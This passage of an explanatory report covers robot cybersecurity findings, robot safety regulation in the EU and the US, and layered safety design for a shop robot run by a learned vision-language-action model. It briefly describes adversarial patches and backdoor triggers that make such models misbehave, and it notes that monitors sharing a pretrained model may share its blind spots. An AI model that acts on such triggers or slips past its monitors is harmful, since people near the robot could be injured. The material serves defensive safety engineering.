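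These findings describe what an intruder could do and don't cover injuries. The team found signs in the exoskeleton's software that someone might be able to reverse a motor's force, but did not confirm this on the machine. It identified two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading code, and saw one of the window cleaner's flaws once but couldn't reproduce it.

Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, which developed the AI program and a security product for robots. They rated the severity of the flaws themselves, classing 30 of the 38 as critical or high. Their ties to the company are a reason to be cautious about these ratings and their call for AI-based defences. The ties give less reason to doubt the basic finding, because whether a robot checks who is sending a command is a question of fact.

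The team reported that the AI-assisted work took about 7 hours and estimated that experts would have needed 33. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and an outside team that examined the exoskeleton without the AI program got similar results in about 5 hours. Still, AI tools now let someone with little knowledge of robots find flaws that once required a specialist, and manufacturers can use the same tools before they sell a product.

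IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by one of the paper's co-authors, compares the results with his 2017 tests of more than a dozen robots, which had the same kinds of flaws, including unprotected network services and unsigned updates. Four of six manufacturers replied to the reports then. In the new study, the researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers.

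Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to register the flaws in CVE, the main public catalogue of security flaws, because they think it does little to get products repaired. An entry doesn't fix a flaw, but without one, a shop or an owner has no easy way to find out whether the flaw still exists. In the meantime, a safety rope tied inside the room will hold a window-cleaning robot if its suction fails, whether because of a hacker or a flat battery.

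### Scores for humanoids

Surve and colleagues narrowed 530 papers down to 89, from which they collected 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. They then scored how well three humanoids were protected. For each attack, they multiplied how well a defence works in general by how fully the manufacturer has installed it, which gives its effectiveness e. They combined the defences like this:

coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

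Two defences that are each 50 per cent effective together give 75 per cent coverage. A robot's final score is its average coverage across all the attacks that apply to it, weighted towards likely and harmful ones. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5 per cent. The G1 EDU, made by the Chinese company Unitree, scored 48.9 per cent, and SoftBank's Pepper scored 39.9 per cent.

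The formula assumes that defences fail independently, although two that rely on the same key would both fail if it were stolen. The scores also come from data sheets and other public documents, so a company that describes its security well may score higher than one that says little. When Surve and colleagues varied their inputs at random by up to 25 per cent, the scores moved by only three or four points, so small errors in judgement don't matter much. The test doesn't check whether the documents were accurate. The researchers warn against using the scores to rank robots with different abilities, since a robot can score well because it lacks a part that someone could attack.

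Designers need to consider how quickly a robot's defences respond to an attack. A walking robot often recalculates its movements within 10 milliseconds, and researchers made a small humanoid fall by disrupting the timing of its balance program. A defence that responds more slowly can help explain a fall but not prevent it. One intrusion prevention system took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react on a social robot, long enough for a robot moving at one metre per second to travel about a metre. A review found no major publicly documented attack on a humanoid by 2025, although few humanoids were then working among the public.

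### European security rules

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires manufacturers and integrators to assess whether an attack could make the robot dangerous and, if so, to protect it, for instance by preventing unauthorised changes to its safety settings.

The EU's Machinery Regulation makes a similar duty binding from 20 January 2027. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect the software and data that safety depends on against both accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any change to that software, authorized or not. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. "Reasonably foreseeable" is open to interpretation, but a manufacturer could hardly argue that it excludes malicious commands sent to a robot that accepts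 commands from anyone.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more broadly, including many household robots. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main requirements apply, products must be secure by default and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Manufacturers must also have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, so a reply like Hypershell's would be hard to defend. Cars and medical devices have their own rules.

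### The American list of foreign robots

The United States screens robots by where they are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the authorisation they need to be sold in the country. According to Mondaq, the rule covers ground robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) that have sensors, a network connection and software for navigation or remote control. This includes humanoids and four-legged robots, but not fixed industrial arms, medical robots or drones.

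A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components is domestic. A robot built in Ohio with $10,000 of components, including $4,000 of Japanese motors, is therefore foreign. The Department of War can exempt a robot or a class of robots if it finds no unacceptable risk.

Updates are the best argument for screening robots by origin. A robot that passes every security test today may receive a harmful update with a valid signature next year. Buyers therefore have to trust the manufacturer, and a government may be able to force a company under its control to cooperate. Testing a few humanoids beforehand would offer little protection if a hostile state could command thousands of them in another country.

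But a robot's country of origin is weak evidence of whether it has ordinary security flaws. Surve and colleagues mention 86 vulnerabilities that Alias Robotics found in controllers from the Danish company Universal Robots. They also mention researchers who made an arm from the Swiss company ABB show its operator a false status. An American lawnmower that accepts commands from anyone would not be on the list. The rule also treats a Danish robot like a Chinese one, although the two governments pose very different risks. When officials decide whether to grant an exemption, they consider the company's plans to manufacture in the United States, which may help American industry but doesn't make a robot harder to hack.

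Under the listing, people can also keep the robots they own, and companies can go on importing and selling models that are already authorised. A waiver lets these models receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. The updates can fix known flaws, but they also keep open the route that worried the government.

Screening by origin is easiest to justify at places like military bases and ports, where a foreign government would have the most to gain. For a robot in a shop or a home, requiring authentication for every command and update would address more of the flaws that researchers have found. An independent limit on speed and force would help in both settings, because it restricts what an intruder or a harmful update can make the robot do, as long as the update can't change the limit.

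## Combining the controls around a robot run by a learned model

A separate limit on speed and force restricts what an intruder can make a robot do. It also restricts what the robot's own controller can do by mistake, which matters more when the controller learned its behaviour from data. But such limits depend on the robot's task, tools and load, which a learned controller can change from one minute to the next.

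### What a learned controller changes

A vision-language-action model computes a robot's next joint movements from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, whereas a conventional factory arm replays positions that a programmer stored. Such models are a prominent kind of robot foundation model. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) defines a robot foundation model as one that adapts to varied tasks, settings and robots with little extra engineering or training. The owner of a robot run by a vision-language-action model may be able to give it a new job just by asking.

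This flexibility means nobody can list the robot's behaviour in advance. Suppose a shop has 200 products, 50 places where each might be, and 20 places where a customer might stand. That makes 200,000 combinations, before counting differences in lighting, clothing or wording. At one minute per test, trying them all would take 139 days of continuous testing.

Testers can try a sample of tasks instead, but they need a large one to detect rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot moves dangerously in fewer than one task in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a dangerous movement. At two minutes per task, that takes 1,000 hours. They would have to start again after an update to the model.

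A robot that behaves well in one scene may behave badly in a very similar one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that disrupt or control a robot by changing the brightness of the picture or by placing a printed patch or the word "Stop" in it. An attacker can also tamper with a model so that an everyday object, such as a yellow CD, triggers bad behaviour. Similar failures might happen without an attacker, because an ordinary shop also has changing light and signs with words on them.

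Even a well-trained model has incomplete information. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, so a full kettle may look like an empty one. The scene also changes while the model is computing. If the computation takes 0.2 seconds and a customer's hand is moving at one metre per second, the hand will be 20 centimetres from where the camera saw it.

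The harm a robot can do depends as much on what it is holding as on how it moves. An arm that swings a sponge towards a customer at 0.3 metres per second is harmless, but the same swing with an open cup of boiling water could scald someone. The integrator of a factory cell knows what the gripper will hold, whereas a robot run by a learned model may pick up something that nobody considered.

### Which external limits still hold

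The power cut-off and the limits on distance, speed and force still work when a learned model controls the robot, because they don't depend on how the model chose a movement. But each relies on something about the robot that the model can change.

| Control | What still works | What may no longer be true |
|---|---|---|
| Safety distance | The arm stops when somebody comes too close, whatever path it was following | The arm reaches no further than its gripper |
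| Speed limit | A separate controller keeps the joints below a set speed | The load is light enough for the arm to stop in the expected time |
| Force limit | The arm stops pushing at a set force | Whatever touches the person is blunt |
| Power cut-off | The motors stop and the brakes hold | The gripper holds nothing that could fall or spill |

These assumptions can easily fail when the robot holds something long, such as a broom. Suppose an arm turns at the shoulder, and its gripper is one metre out and moving at 0.5 metres per second. If the gripper holds a 1.2-metre broom that points straight outwards, the far end is 2.2 metres from the shoulder and moves at 1.1 metres per second. That is more than twice the gripper's speed, even though the speed limit on the joints is working correctly.

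Designers must also decide what a gripper does when the power is cut. If it opens, it drops what it is holding, and if it stays closed, it keeps hold of a trapped finger. A reasonable compromise is a spring just strong enough to hold light goods but weak enough for anyone to pull the gripper open.

Owners can restore many of the old assumptions by limiting what the robot can do. They can give it a fixed list of tasks and a gripper that can't hold a broom, and keep dangerous objects out of its reach. The robot loses some of the flexibility they paid for, but engineers can then calculate distances and forces for the worst load it could carry.

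### A robot in a shop

Suppose a shop uses a wheeled robot to fetch goods for customers. The robot weighs 100 kilograms, drives at up to 0.5 metres per second and has a one-metre arm that lifts up to 3 kilograms. A learned model chooses its movements. A laser scanner near the floor and a separate safety controller can stop the wheels and arm, and the robot has a wired emergency stop. Unlike a humanoid, it stays upright without power because its base is wide and heavy.

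| Hazard | Control | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The base pins a customer's leg against a shelf | Scanner, low speed near people, and a bumper that cuts the power | The brakes keep the robot where it is until somebody releases them |
| A wheel runs over a crawling child's hand | A bumper that reaches almost to the floor | The scanner's beam passes above the hand, so only the bumper protects it |
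| The arm hits somebody | Speed and force limits | Limits based on adults may be too high for a child |
| The robot drops something from a shelf | Only light, unbreakable goods above waist height | A customer puts a glass jar back on the wrong shelf |
| The robot carries a blade or a hot drink | A locked cabinet that the robot can't open | A customer leaves scissors among the sponges |
| The robot tips over | A heavy base and a weight limit on the arm | A child climbs on it |
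| An intruder or a harmful update takes control | Authenticated commands, and limits that an update can't change | The robot does something harmful within the limits |

The most dependable controls in the table are the locked cabinet and the choice of goods, because they remove a hazard before the robot moves. Limiting the arm's speed does not reduce the energy of a falling jar. A one-kilogram jar that falls 0.8 metres onto a child's head hits with about 8 joules of energy, whereas the industrial limit for a brief impact on a hand works out at about half a joule.

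The shop can also reduce contact between customers and the arm. If the robot puts each item on a tray and folds its arm before the customer takes the item, nobody has to reach towards a moving gripper. A safety controller can keep the arm folded whenever the wheels are turning. It only has to check joint positions and wheel speed, so it doesn't have to recognize customers or goods.

Keeping the robot at a safe distance is harder. If it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes in another 0.5, the separation formula for factory robots requires about 1.3 metres, before allowances for reach or sensor error. In an aisle 1.5 metres wide, the robot would have to stop for nearly every customer. The shop could let it come closer if it slowed to 0.2 metres per second, which would reduce its kinetic energy from 12.5 joules to 2. The shop would then rely on low speed and the bumper to keep a collision mild.

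A permit can require a trained supervisor on the premises, who can release the brakes or remove a misplaced jar but will usually be too slow to prevent a collision. Registering the owner and requiring insurance make it easier for an injured customer to get compensation. These controls are worth having, but the robot's hardware and the layout of the shop have to provide most of the immediate protection.

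### Why the layers must fail separately

The shop robot has several layers of protection, so that one can work when another fails. Suppose a customer steps into its path in a dangerous way ten times a year. A camera check should stop the robot, the laser scanner should stop it if the camera check fails, and the bumper should cut the power before a light touch becomes an injury. If each layer fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

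10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is one accident in 100,000 years. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three layers at once. Those shared failures alone produce:

10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents a year

This is one accident per robot every 200 years, about 500 times the earlier rate. A chain with 1,000 such robots would go from one accident a century to five a year. Halving the dangerous situations, for instance by running the robots when the shop is quiet, would halve the accidents in either case.

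A camera that feeds both the controller and the safety check is a shared cause of failure. If the camera misses a customer, the controller can drive the robot towards that customer without the check stopping it. Layers that share no parts can also fail together. For example, a person in glare, in a crowd or crouching behind a display can be hard for several sensors to detect at once.

| Assumption about the three layers | Accidents a year, one robot | Accidents a year, 1,000 robots |
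|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| The camera causes half the dangerous situations and also disables the camera check in them | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| In 5% of situations each layer fails one time in five, and in the rest none fails | 0.004 | 4 |
| All three layers share 5% of their failures | 0.005 | 5 |

In the third row, each layer still fails once in 100 times on average, and nothing physically connects the layers. Testing each layer separately would give the same reassuring result as in the first row, so testers need to try all the layers together in the hardest conditions.

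A fault in a single battery, computer, network or software update can also disable several layers of protection. Software that checks a learned controller may share its blind spots. Kojima and colleagues report that researchers use vision-language models, which connect images with text, to monitor a robot's behaviour for failures. If the monitor and the controller were built from the same pretrained model, both may misread the same scene. A human supervisor who watches the robot's camera feed also depends on that camera.

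For the shop robot, the scanner and bumper should have their own wiring to the safety controller, which should be able to stop the motors without the main computer. An inspector can cover the camera, disconnect the network and freeze the main computer, one at a time, and check that the robot still stops. These tests will find the simple shared causes of failure, but not every one. At 0.005 accidents a year, a shop would expect to wait 200 years for its first accident, so waiting for accidents is a poor way to find the rest.

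### How robot foundation models score on safety

Kube and colleagues, two of whom work for Siemens, carried out the largest readiness assessment. They drew up 149 criteria for industrial use from 125 papers about industrial robots and applied them to 324 robot foundation models. They used GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, to make the 48,276 decisions this required. It received one paper and one criterion at a time, with instructions to reject any criterion that the paper did not clearly support.

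The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12 per cent. Safety was one of the weakest areas. Only 11 models, or 3.4 per cent, met any of the 18 safety criteria, and the highest safety score was four out of 18. These are some of the results that bear most directly on the shop robot, including three from other parts of the assessment:

| Criterion | Models that met it, out of 324 |
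|---|---|
| Has several independent safety mechanisms | 5 |
| Lets a person interrupt it at any time | 4 |
| Refuses dangerous commands, such as "grab knife and throw" | 1 |
| Separates safety checks from the choice of action | 1 |
| Detects people in and around its workspace and adapts to them | 0 |
| Adapts when somebody swaps a sensor or tool during operation | 0 |
| Keeps its safety rules in force after retraining | 0 |
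| Follows the relevant safety standards | 0 |

These scores measure what the papers document, since nobody tested the robots for this assessment. A laboratory robot may have an emergency stop that its developers didn't mention, and an integrator can add a scanner to any of these robots. Some criteria are also very strict. For example, following safety rules in every reported test isn't enough for a model to count as "always" following them.

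To check the method, an expert scored three of the papers and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 96.6 per cent of 447 decisions, but GPT-5.1 missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert thought a model had met. The check was weak for safety, because the expert found only one safety criterion met across the three papers. Only 17 of the survey's 5,832 safety decisions were positive, about 0.3 per cent, so a few mistakes could change the individual counts considerably but would not change the overall result.

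The newest models in the assessment date from late 2025, so more recent ones may do better. But safety scores were low in every year compared and showed no clear, steady rise in any area assessed. A shopkeeper can reasonably conclude that a robot's learned model probably provides very little of the protection the shop needs, and that somebody has to add the rest.

Other surveys identify similar gaps without scoring individual models. Kojima and colleagues found much room for research on preventing accidents after a robot enters service and on robots that physically interact with people. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that safety tests have not kept pace with what the models can do. Researchers are developing new tests, such as *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that covers physical safety, situations with people close by, and semantic safety, which depends on what objects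 and instructions mean.

### Strict limits or a built-in understanding of harm

Some people hold that external limits are enough if they are strict enough. Their best evidence is that engineers can verify a limit but can't yet verify a learned controller. For simple machines, they can prove that a controller will keep within its limits. The proof works when the robot's motion follows a linear equation:

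next x = A × x + B × u

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, u is the command, and A and B describe how the machine responds. The proof can hold even if A and B are slightly wrong. But robots with learned controllers mostly don't move this simply, and Kojima and colleagues write that the question of when and how to guarantee their safety "remains largely unanswered".

The poor record of built-in safety also supports strict limits for now. Kube and colleagues credited only one model in 324 with refusing dangerous commands. Kojima and colleagues cite a study in which leading models often failed or behaved unsafely when given automatically generated instructions meant to expose weaknesses.

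Others argue that a useful home robot needs some understanding of harm, because many harmful actions stay within any reasonable limit on speed and force. A robot can slowly and gently give someone the wrong pills, leave a bag on the stairs or put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Some useful actions also exceed limits that make sense for other tasks. To lift a 70-kilogram person out of bed, a robot has to support nearly 700 newtons, whereas the industrial limit for sustained force on a hand is 140. A robot that lifts people therefore has to distinguish supporting someone's back from crushing someone's fingers.

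Kojima and colleagues also consider what happens after an accident. They write that in a factory, pressing the emergency stop solves the problem. This is too optimistic, since a stopped arm can keep a person pinned, but factories at least have trained coworkers nearby. In a home, a robot that has knocked over someone who lives alone may be the only one there to call an ambulance. The robot could call for help as a fixed response to a collision, but it would have to judge the situation to decide whether to move away or help the person up.

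Specialised machines already do some of these jobs without understanding anything. A patient hoist lifts people in a sling while a carer holds the button, and a locked dispenser releases the right pills at the right time. Defenders of strict limits can cite such machines, which is a good argument for any single task but less convincing for a general-purpose robot, whose main attraction is that it replaces many specialised machines.

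Some researchers are trying to add a filter that changes dangerous commands before the robot carries them out. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) is an example of this work. A simple filter could limit how fast the robot approaches a person:

highest approach speed = a × (distance − margin)

If a is 1 per second and the margin is 0.3 metres, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 1.3 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.5 metres away. At 0.3 metres, it has to stop approaching. The learned model can choose any path that respects the limit, so the robot stops less often than with a fixed safety distance. But the filter needs a reliable measurement of distance, and it applies the same limit whether the robot is carrying a cup of boiling water or a sponge. It also has to be fast, because a check that adds delay can make a correct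 decision useless, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns.

An owner can combine external limits with a controller that recognises danger. The controller reduces the number of dangerous situations, and the limits reduce the chance that each one ends in injury. If a better controller avoided nine of the shop robot's ten dangerous situations a year, the accident rate with shared failures would fall from 0.005 to about 0.0005, assuming that the remaining situation doesn't also defeat the external limits. Weakening the limits because the controller has improved would be a mistake, since nobody can verify the controller's judgement as thoroughly as a scanner or a bumper.

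In the shop, strict limits can provide most of the protection, because the owner chooses the goods, the layout and the robot's tasks. A household that wants its robot to cook can't lock away every knife and kettle. Until developers can show that a robot reliably recognises such dangers, giving it fewer jobs is safer.
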